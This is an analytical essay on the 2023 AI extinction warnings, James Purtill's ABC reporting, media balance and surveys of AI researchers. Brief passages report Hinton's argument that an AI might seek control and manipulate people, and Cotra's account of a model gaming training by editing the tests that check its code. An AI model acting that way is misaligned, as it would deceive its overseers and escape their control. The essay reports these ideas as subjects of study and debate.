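# James Purtill's ABC reporting on the 2023 AI extinction warnings

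## James Purtill and the three AI warnings of 2023

James Purtill is a technology reporter at ABC Science, part of Australia's public broadcaster, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. He previously reported for ABC News and for Hack, the current affairs program of the youth station triple j. He is a generalist, and his author biography on John Menadue's website lists topics from social media to solar panels and from artificial intelligence to electric vehicles (Purtill, 2024). He wrote about GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI, in 2022, but his later work also covered subjects unrelated to AI. *Journey down the rabbit hole of PhD acknowledgements wins UNSW Press Bragg* (Menezes, 2025) reported that he was a runner-up for the 2025 Bragg Prize for science writing with an essay on air conditioning, and in early 2026 the ABC credited him on a podcast episode about the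 backyard sprinkler.

Three public warnings about advanced AI made world news within about ten weeks in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause in AI training. At the start of May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in California, published a one-sentence statement about extinction. All three drew on the idea of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many versions of the worry involve superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Sceptics (people who think the extinction claim is wrong, unsupported or a distraction) pointed instead to present harms, the damage AI systems already do through misinformation, bias, surveillance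 and lost work. How much space a reporter should have given each side depends on what the warnings claimed and the grounds for those claims.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the same month, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. Other AI research could continue. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), which replied to critics, added that systems already on the market could stay there.

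The signatories' reason was that laboratories were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked the reader four questions, about propaganda, the automation of jobs, "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and losing control of civilisation. The first two concern present harms on a larger scale and the last two concern existential risks, although the word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Much of the rest proposed ordinary regulation, such as new authorities, watermarks on synthetic media, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm.

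The institute dated the letter 22 March, but the public saw it about a week later, after someone shared an embargoed copy on social media. InnovationAus' *Aussie academics join push to pause AI training beyond GPT-4* reported 1,125 signatures late on Wednesday 29 March. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 by Friday. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, from the same week, gave a figure above 30,000. That probably includes unverified names, since the institute had stopped displaying new signatures while it checked them. The institute's page now shows a total of 31,810.

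The best-known AI researchers on the list were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The institute's staff had consulted both while drafting. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. Communications of the ACM noted that the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not.

InnovationAus listed 16 signatories from Australian universities and government agencies, most of them at the Australian National University and the University of Melbourne. A few worked on AI or on its ethics and law: Richard Dazeley, a professor of artificial intelligence and machine learning at Deakin; Peter Vamplew, a professor of information technology at Federation University; Seth Lazar, who works on machine intelligence and normative theory at the ANU; and Kimberlee Weatherall, a professor of law at Sydney. The list also included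 professors of molecular evolution, mathematics and materials science.

Anyone who reported the list in its first hours risked an error because impersonators had signed as Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Pirate Wires also found the names of Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule, and Anthony Aguirre of the institute confirmed to the publication that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake. The Altman forgery mattered most because it made him appear to be asking his own company to stop. Some of the real signatories had reservations. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought the letter was imperfect but right in spirit, and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, doubted that a six-month pause was the best idea.

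Criticism also came from researchers whose work the letter cited. The institute cited twelve works to support its claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. One was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and that nobody could tell what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute replied that the amount of computation in a training run is a fair proxy for a model's power. In a joint statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, and rejected the rest as "fearmongering and AI hype". The summary in *Statement from the listed authors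 of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause”*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that a citation claims an author's support for one sentence, not the whole letter. This does not quite answer Bender's complaint. In posts that Vice quoted, she objected that the sentence itself misused the paper, because the paper discussed concentrated power, oppression and damage to the information and natural environments, and never AI that was too powerful. Dan Hendrycks, another cited researcher, stood by the letter and told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating effects. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement two months later.

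### Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton, then 75, had shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, which learn from data and underlie modern chatbots. Metz (2023) broke the news of his resignation on 1 May in the *New York Times* article *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*. Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He told Metz he had not wanted to publicly criticise Google or other companies until he had quit.

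This became the popular story that a famous scientist had resigned to denounce his industry. Metz introduced him as the newest member of "a growing chorus of critics". Hinton corrected the impression on Twitter the same day, writing that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) and Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* both carried the correction. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* records remarks he made two days after the *Times* article, in which he gave his age as part of the reason and said again that he did not think Google had done anything wrong. This affects what his warning is worth as evidence. He was explaining a change of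 mind about a technology, not revealing inside information about an employer as a whistleblower would, and other researchers could examine his reasons as well as he could.

Those reasons were fairly specific. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, summarised an interview in which Hinton compared the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain with the trillion or fewer in the technology behind ChatGPT. He said that GPT-4 nevertheless knew hundreds of times more than any one person, and so might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. Copies of a model can also share what they learn almost instantly, which people cannot do. He no longer thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Here too, the coverage went further than he did. One of Hamilton's subheadings describes AI as possibly smarter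 than us already, whereas Hinton's words were "very close to it now". DW credited him with the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", almost certainly by mistake, since that is the wording of the pause letter.

At the conference Brown covered, Hinton also described how greater intelligence might become dangerous. He said somebody will sooner or later let AI systems set their own subgoals. Such a system would find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", since control helps with almost any other aim. If it were much cleverer than people, it could get its way by manipulating them, without acting directly. He called this an existential threat and admitted he had no solution. He thought scientists should not scale up the technology until they knew whether they could control it. Fortune (2023) reported that he nevertheless did not back the pause, because he expected the research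 to happen in China if it stopped in the United States.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement of 30 May declares, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) named Altman, Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, among more than 350 signatories. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also signed, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

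The list therefore included people whom the pause letter had not persuaded. Altman had faulted that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Fortune (2023) remarked that the new one-sentence statement hardly had more nuance. But the statement gave people less to disagree with, since it did not require signatories to stop anything. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, could open with the fact that the people giving the warning were building the technology.

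### Objections and answers

The 22-word statement doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction. Sceptics had made a similar complaint about the pause letter. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* accepts that misinformation, safety and effects on labour are real problems, but not in the form the letter implied. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called the letter's questions about machines replacing humanity "nonsense", but allowed that long-term concerns could be valid.

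Some of the signatories had described elsewhere how AI could lead to catastrophe. Hinton had made his argument about subgoals and control, and Tegmark spoke of people gradually losing control over civilisation. The institute pointed to misuse, citing researchers who showed in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could also design novel biochemical weapons. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, a critic of the pause letter and another of the cited researchers, also argued that present-day AI could worsen the risk of nuclear war by influencing decisions, without reaching human-level intelligence.

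These accounts make catastrophe conceivable, but they explain much less about how anything would kill everyone or how likely that is. Hendrycks's appeal to rare disasters is a fair reason to pay attention, but it applies to any disaster someone can describe. Making this one a global priority requires some further reason to think it more likely than most. Hinton later put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Three of the five experts asked in The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* said no.

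Other critics asked who benefits from the warnings. A company that calls its product powerful enough to end humanity is also advertising it, and Narayanan warned that exaggerating AI's capabilities would lead firms to lock their models down further. Mitchell thought the pause letter's narrative served the supporters of the institute, whose major donors include the Musk Foundation. Tegmark found the suspicion that Musk was slowing down competitors "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. The charge of self-interest fits the extinction statement better than the letter, because the leading laboratories' chief executives signed the statement, which cost them nothing, but not the call for a pause, which would have cost their companies money. However, Bengio and Russell were academics, Hinton had just given up his post, and some executives wanted less alarm. Aidan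 Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, called debate about extinction "an absurd use of our time". A possible motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

Gebru and her co-authors pressed the complaint about attention hardest. An essay in Scientific American contrasted the extinction statement with wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, called the pause letter "essentially misdirection". The institute answered that the two concerns were not mutually exclusive and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against present harms. Some people outside the institute took a similar position. VentureBeat reported on a separate statement about AI harms, which Gebru signed, and quoted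 Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, who shared it along with a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserved urgent attention. The two concerns are compatible in principle, but neither camp offered figures on whether headlines about extinction crowded out other reporting in practice.

### Three kinds of news

The pause letter was a policy demand, which a reporter can test by asking who would comply and who would check. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed the results, including congressional hearings, White House meetings and a stronger draft of the EU law. In it, Aguirre complained that companies were still rushing to build more powerful systems, and Marcus complained that no new laws had passed.

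Hinton's departure was a form of testimony, so its weight depends on what he was in a position to know. Few people knew more about how neural networks learn, but he had no comparable expertise in elections, warfare or arms treaties, on which he also gave opinions that month.

The extinction statement placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No event could confirm or refute that comparison within a news cycle, which helps explain why so much of the coverage focused on who had signed.

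A verified name on such a list shows that a person was willing to endorse a text in public, though they may not agree with all of it, as Marcus and Mostaque made plain. When the signatories know the field, their names are a good reason to examine the argument and stop treating it as a fringe belief, but they are weaker evidence that the argument is right. Several hundred people who have read the same few books and papers do not provide several hundred independent pieces of evidence, and a professor of molecular evolution adds little on the behaviour of neural networks. An open letter also leaves out everyone who read it and declined to sign. Surveys of AI researchers are a better guide to expert opinion because they can count the people who disagree.

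## What Purtill's articles reported and whom they quoted

Searches turned up no 2023 article by Purtill on the pause letter, Hinton's departure or the extinction statement. He may have written some, but without their text there is no way to say whom he quoted or how he framed the dispute.

The closest evidence is *Danny's workmate is called GPT-3* (Purtill, 2022), which looked at how businesses and students were using GPT-3 two years after OpenAI introduced it. The ABC published it on 29 May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out and almost exactly a year before the extinction statement. Because it was a feature about a product and not a report on a dispute, it can show how Purtill explained the technology and chose his sources, but not how he would weigh a claim about extinction against its critics.

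### The people he quoted

Purtill quoted nine people. He seems to have interviewed them himself, since he credited no quotation to another outlet and mentioned that one was speaking from Johannesburg and another from Mumbai. The table lists them in order of appearance, with the number of paragraphs in which he quoted each directly.

| Person | Post | Paragraphs | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danny Mahoney | Owner of a digital marketing company in Melbourne | 7 | Speed, cost and quality of AI text |
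| Sebastian Marks | Owner of a motorcycle company in Perth | 2 | Using AI for office writing |
| Nick Duncan | Co-founder of ContentBot, a writing tool | 6 | Demand for the tools, and their errors |
| Ankur Pandey | Co-founder of LongShot AI, a writing tool | 4 | Growth of the industry |
| Alex Cardinell | Chief executive of Article Forge, a writing tool that advertises to students | 2 | Why customers buy it |
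| Lucinda McKnight | Curriculum expert at Deakin University | 4 | Students' use of AI |
| Anthony Mullen | Research director for AI at the consulting firm Gartner | 4 | Effects on creative industries |
| Alan Thompson | Independent AI researcher and consultant | 10 | How the models work, and where they are heading |
| Jeremy Howard | Data scientist and honorary professor at the University of Queensland | 2 | Australians' lack of interest in AI |

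None of the nine spoke about extinction. Five of them used or sold AI writing tools, and those five account for 21 of the 41 quoted paragraphs.

Some of the people quoted also criticised the technology, so the article is less promotional than those numbers suggest. Duncan, who was selling a product built on GPT-3, was the bluntest about it: "It's terrible at fact-checking. It actually makes up facts." Mahoney said early on that AI gave him the same quality of content faster, and later that text produced purely by AI was either too wordy or made no sense. Purtill also tried the model himself. When he asked it to write about the 2022 Australian election, it gave the date as 2 July instead of 21 May.

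The people Purtill left out matter more than the balance among those he quoted. Mahoney called writers expensive, and Marks had stopped using content agencies, but Purtill quoted no response from writers or agencies. He also quoted no researcher critical of language models, although *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* had come out the year before. McKnight, who came closest to an outside critic, thought schools should get students to acknowledge AI as a source rather than punish them for using it.

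### How he explained the technology

Purtill began his explanation of language models with deep learning, in which a computer receives labelled examples, such as images tagged "dog" or "not dog", and works out for itself which features to look for. He then described the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3, which Google researchers had found to be good at predicting the next word in a sentence. He compared it to a much more powerful version of the auto-complete on a phone, and Thompson called it a "very, very good statistical guesser". This is a fair account for a general reader, but his history of the industry is less reliable. He attributed the boom in writing tools to OpenAI's decision in November 2021 to open GPT-3 to all developers, although he also wrote that dozens of the tools had launched early that year.

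Purtill was more dramatic about what remained unexplained. He ended his introduction with "And we have no idea how the AI models are doing it", and later wrote that it was impossible to know the internal process of computation. This overstated the problem, because a model's developers can inspect every number and calculation in it, although working out what they mean is hard. Still, he had told his readers about this problem ten months before the pause letter gave it as a reason to stop training. He wrote that it was a problem for driverless cars, which rely on AI for life-and-death decisions, but did not discuss the much broader danger raised in the letter, that people could lose control of AI.

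The article comes closest to the later warnings in five of its roughly 110 paragraphs, near the end. Purtill described Gato, a new system from Google's DeepMind that could do many kinds of task, and reported that its makers saw it as a precursor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to learn any intellectual task that a person can. He added that AGI could in theory replace people in any occupation. Thompson said that AGI used to be expected around 2045, but "I'm seeing the beginnings of AGI right now".

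Nobody in the article responded to Thompson's forecast, so a reader in 2022 could not tell whether other researchers agreed. In the next sentence, Purtill wrote that AI tools doing creative work were no longer science fiction. The article had given good evidence for that narrower point, but putting it straight after the forecast makes the forecast sound more settled than it was. As a consultant, Thompson also had a stake in the subject. He later reposted the article on his own website, which now advertises his newsletter about AI.

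The article contains no estimate of the risk of catastrophe and no account of how one might happen. Its only mention of machines overtaking people is in a sample of GPT-3's output. Given the prompt "Write a news story about AI", the model generated a paragraph with the claim that AI was "about to surpass human intelligence". Purtill wrote that the tool had "burped out" the text, and he used it to judge the quality of the prose.

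Purtill was fairly careful with commercial claims. He reported that companies paid OpenAI about six US cents for 750 words. He presented LongShot's figure of 12,000 users and Article Forge's promise that its essays could pass plagiarism checks as the companies' own claims. He did not ask whether AI companies gain from making their products sound more powerful than they are, which became a common objection to the warnings in 2023.

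The article presented GPT-3 mostly in terms of work. Its headline, which an editor may have written, calls GPT-3 a workmate and says readers have probably read its output without knowing. Both ideas are also in the article's text. Purtill describes Mahoney's "workmate" as one that never sleeps or takes a break. Mahoney is the first and last person quoted, and he ends the article by saying that anyone who spends much time online is reading AI content "without even realising".

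## How his reporting compares with other coverage and with expert opinion

### The ABC's test of balance

Australian law makes the ABC's board responsible for ensuring that its news is accurate and impartial, and the ABC's Code of Practice sets out how staff should meet that duty. Arthur's briefing for the Australian parliament, *Australian Broadcasting Corporation Amendment (Fair and Balanced) Bill 2017*, quotes the Code's description of impartiality. Staff should treat people fairly and keep an open mind, and the balance of their coverage should depend on "the weight of evidence". Over time, the main views on a contested matter should all get a hearing, though not necessarily an equal amount of time. *Investigation concepts* (2018), a guide from Australia's broadcasting regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), reproduces the related standards. Standard 4.1 calls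 for "due impartiality". Under standard 4.2, the ABC must not, over time, knowingly exclude any "significant strand of thought or belief within the community" or give it disproportionate space.

Ofcom, the British regulator, defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the type of program. Due weight similarly means giving each view space in proportion to the evidence and expert support behind it. A reporter creates false balance by presenting two views as equally supported when they are not.

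When the ABC science program Catalyst covered vaccination, ACMA decided the ABC did not have to include natural-therapy organisations, given the weight of the scientific evidence. It was stricter about The Science Show, which had reported on the evidence for climate change. The ABC argued that it owed listeners other perspectives only if the program had put forward a viewpoint. ACMA disagreed because the subject was a matter of public debate, although it found the ABC had aired a range of perspectives over time. ACMA investigates only broadcasts, and it judged The Science Show under an older code, so neither ruling binds a reporter who writes for the ABC's website. Still, ACMA's reasoning suggests that even a reporter who only relays a disputed warning has to consider the other side.

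The ABC does not have to air "clearly fringe views held by small minorities", according to guidance it reissued before the 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. B&T reported the guidance in *ABC Reissues Editorial Guidelines In Run-Up To Voice Referendum*.

These rules are much harder to apply to AI and extinction. Researchers can measure a vaccine's side effects, but there is no comparable data on extinction caused by AI, so a reporter has to rely on arguments and expert judgement. It is also unclear who the experts are, because someone who can train a neural network may be poor at forecasting its effects on society, and people who specialise in catastrophic risk may have chosen the field because they were already worried.

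The size of the possible loss also matters, as Hendrycks had argued in defending the pause letter. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price made a similar case against a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. A 5 per cent chance of extinction could therefore be the mainstream estimate and still be alarming, which makes it quite different from a theory that 5 per cent of scientists hold.

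### Four reports on the warnings

There is no 2023 article by Purtill to compare, and his 2022 feature on GPT-3 is only loosely comparable. In that feature, he reported a consultant's forecast of AGI's arrival without asking another researcher to respond. Vincent did much the same with a far larger claim in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

Michael Vincent covered the extinction statement for the ABC. He opened with its comparison to pandemics and nuclear war, and soon described the biggest creators of AI as "screaming in unison". He quoted Hendrycks, whose organisation published the statement, and Connor Leahy, the head of the London AI company Conjecture, in six paragraphs each. Altman appeared once, through his testimony to the US Congress. Vincent quoted no sceptic, though even a quick report on a one-sentence statement has room for one objection. Leahy told readers it was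 "commonly accepted that the threats from AI are real". In a story about extinction, that suggests agreement that AI could cause it, an idea Gomez had publicly rejected four weeks earlier.

The ABC returned to the subject in July with ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023), a long feature from its program Background Briefing. It opens with p(doom), a person's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe. Bengio put his at about 20 per cent, based on a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within a decade, a better than 50 per cent chance that AI or people would turn it against humanity on a large scale, and perhaps a 50 per cent chance of holding off the attack. Multiplying the three figures gives 12.5 per cent if the middle one is exactly 50, and the middle one would have to be 80 to reach 20. No data could confirm these figures, but readers could at least see what the estimate was based on.

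Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the American funder Open Philanthropy, also explained in the feature how things might go wrong. Trainers reward a model when its work looks good to them, so it may learn to make bad work look good, for instance by editing the tests that check its code.

The sceptics appear late, in a short section on the case against "doomers". LeCun is quoted only for the phrase "preposterously ridiculous". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales argues that machines have no wants and that the real worry is people misusing them. Bengio and Cotra have roughly four times as many quoted paragraphs as these two. The program should have put Walsh's argument to Cotra, because her account requires only that training push a system towards high scores, not that the system have wants. The staging also favoured the worried side. The program coaxed ChatGPT into listing the tactics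 of a hostile AI, had a clone of the reporter's voice read them out, and kept returning to a magician whose trick kills a bird out of sight. A chatbot's reply to a leading prompt is not evidence of what a future system would do. To its credit, the program told readers that deceptive AI was still theoretical and that many experts were sceptical.

O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, handled the dispute better in much less space. His Associated Press story came out two days after the news of Hinton's departure, and he acknowledged in the first sentence that the scientists giving warnings disagreed about what the dangers were. He presented Hinton's view first, then that of Bengio, who was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton but mainly worried about disinformation, cyber attacks and threats to democracy. Mitchell and Gomez then objected on different grounds.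 Mitchell thought Hinton was skipping over discrimination and abuse that were already happening, and was upset that he had not spoken out at Google after the company forced Gebru out. Gomez thought the fears were "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. O'Brien also disclosed that Hinton had invested in Gomez's company. Readers could see that some critics reject the extinction claim, while others mainly think it gets too much attention.

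*Will AI really destroy humanity?* (2023), from the French news agency AFP, went through the disaster scenarios one at a time. It began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the Earth into them. It then covered killer robots, new poisons and the gradual replacement of people. It placed an objection right beside the claim about poisons. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin could imagine someone spreading anthrax faster with AI's help, but thought this would be a terrible weapon and "not an existential threat". This layout prompts readers to ask how a disaster would happen, which Vincent never explained.

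Some of AFP's other replies were weaker. Kerstin Dautenhahn, a robotics expert at Waterloo University in Canada, said "Robots are not evil", but Bostrom's paperclip machine does its damage without malice. AFP also brought up a racist message that Bostrom sent in the 1990s, which has no bearing on his argument. And AFP implied that language models such as GPT-3 were good at inventing chemical weapons, although the experiment it described used a model for designing medicines.

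Standard 4.2 applies over time, and the ABC met it better than Vincent's report alone would suggest. Background Briefing presented Walsh's views about six weeks later, and in August *Does AI pose a threat to human life* (2023), an episode of the ABC's The Minefield, discussed what kind of threat AI might be. But few people follow a broadcaster's whole output, and anyone who read only Vincent's report could have concluded that experts in the field agreed.

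### Studies of AI coverage in 2023

According to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), research on AI news coverage had mostly neglected risk. An exception is *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), by Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund. They collected 5,846 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, eight American, five British and five Indian. They then used software to label 49,120 sentences about AI by the kind of situation each described, such as a warning or a risk.

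The average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842. The share containing at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and warnings' share of all labels tripled. Two people independently read 400 of the danger-related sentences. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but vague or unspecified threats also roughly doubled.

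Ryazanov and colleagues interpreted this as a shift towards alarmism, which goes slightly beyond their data. More people were issuing warnings by the spring of 2023, so accurate reporting would have included more of them, and counting sentences doesn't reveal whether an article went on to include a critic's reply. The sample also ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, and includes no Australian site.

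Critics of the warnings had feared that talk of extinction would distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich. Dramatic warnings made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as evidence against distraction in individual readers, but points out that extinction talk could still divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

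### Surveys of AI researchers

None of the four reports cited a survey of researchers, although AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, had published the results of its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* in August 2022. Several writers in the *New York Times* and *The Economist* used those results in 2023. The group had contacted about 4,271 people who published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and received 738 responses, a response rate of 17 per cent.

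Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then gave probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, for five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Smaller groups answered a more direct question about the chance that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same result.

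Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated these questions in October 2023, after all three warnings, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They widened the pool to six conferences and journals, and 2,778 researchers took part, or 15 per cent of those contacted.

| Question and result | AI Impacts, 2022 | Grace and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome: median | 5% | 5% |
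| "Extremely bad" outcome: mean | 14% | 9% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome: share giving at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI: median (mean) | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| The same, from inability to control AI: median (mean) | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| The same, from AI within 100 years: median (mean) | Not asked | 5% (14.4%) |

A reporter in the spring of 2023 could have written very different but accurate headlines from the first column. One was "Typical AI researcher sees a 5 per cent chance of disaster", since half the respondents answered 5 per cent or more. Another was "Nearly half of AI researchers see at least a one in ten chance". A third, more reassuring headline could have reported that a quarter of respondents answered zero.

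The median answer of 5 per cent and the finding that 48 per cent of respondents answered 10 per cent or more differ less than they seem to. The midpoint fell just below that 48 per cent, so if about a dozen more people had answered 10 instead of 5, the median would have doubled while the share answering 10 or more barely changed. One sentence could have reported both numbers, along with the quarter of respondents who said zero.

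Small changes in the question also affected the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be due to chance, because different people answered each question, or to a known bias towards vivid stories. The gap reappeared in 2023 with much larger groups, which makes chance a less plausible explanation. Grace and colleagues also cited an experiment on college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

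In each survey, more than four in five of the people contacted did not take part. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, although AI Impacts tried to prevent this by obscuring the topic in its invitation and paying respondents, according to its *FAQ*. Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias in 2023 and found no large one. Another problem is that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, but it is hard to tell whether the thinking caused their worry or resulted from it.

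The surveys are too rough to establish how likely extinction is. They are better evidence of how opinion was divided, and they show fairly clearly that neither the worried researchers nor the sceptics were a fringe. The 2023 respondents were also worried about present harms, and 86 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. But more than two-thirds expected advanced AI to do more good than harm. Coverage that reflected these answers would have treated extinction as a serious but not the most likely outcome, included someone who dismissed it, and given plenty of space to other problems.

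A newer survey asked about AI catastrophes rather than extinction. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT questioned 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community in three anonymous rounds, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (June 2026). The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. With practical precautions, that number fell to five. An event could meet the survey's definition without coming close to extinction, so the results cannot confirm the 2023 statement.

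### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Experts were still divided in October 2025, when The Conversation asked five Australian academics, including Aaron Snoswell and Simon Coghlan, whether AI poses an existential risk. Three said no and two said yes. Five people chosen by editors are not a representative sample of Australian opinion, and yes-or-no answers leave out much of what they think. One academic who said yes cited the survey median of about 5 per cent and called it small but "not negligible", though someone else could accept the same figure and say no.

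The Future of Life Institute published a new statement on superintelligence that month. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories, and The Decoder reported that Prince Harry and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice had also signed. Russell called it a proposal for adequate safety measures, not a moratorium in the usual sense. A month later, El Louadi challenged two publications in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). He read them as saying superintelligent AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, and he examined each step of the argument, from an intelligence explosion to a superintelligence with lethal aims.

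The argument reached a far larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Some people saw this as fear marketing ahead of the company's share listing, and people had voiced similar suspicions in 2023. Axios noted that people inside a laboratory can use "10 per cent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker warn of a one in ten chance of disaster.

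By then, readers had seen "10 per cent" used in at least three senses. Hubinger meant extinction within ten years. The experts in the Queensland study meant a catastrophe within five years, possibly a purely financial one. In the 2022 survey, it was a threshold for any extremely bad long-run outcome, with no date. If a reporter leaves out the event and the deadline, these sound like the same finding.

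None of this can settle whether a 2023 article was fair, because that depends on what its author could have found out before the deadline. In May 2023 that included the warnings, the published objections, the 2022 survey and sceptics who were willing to talk. Humanity's survival since then does not prove the sceptics right, because even Hinton's later estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction over three decades makes survival through the first three years by far the most likely result. Greater alarm in 2026 also does not mean that the people who had doubts in 2023 were a fringe. Experts were divided, so a report that left out the sceptics misdescribed the field, whichever side proves to be right.
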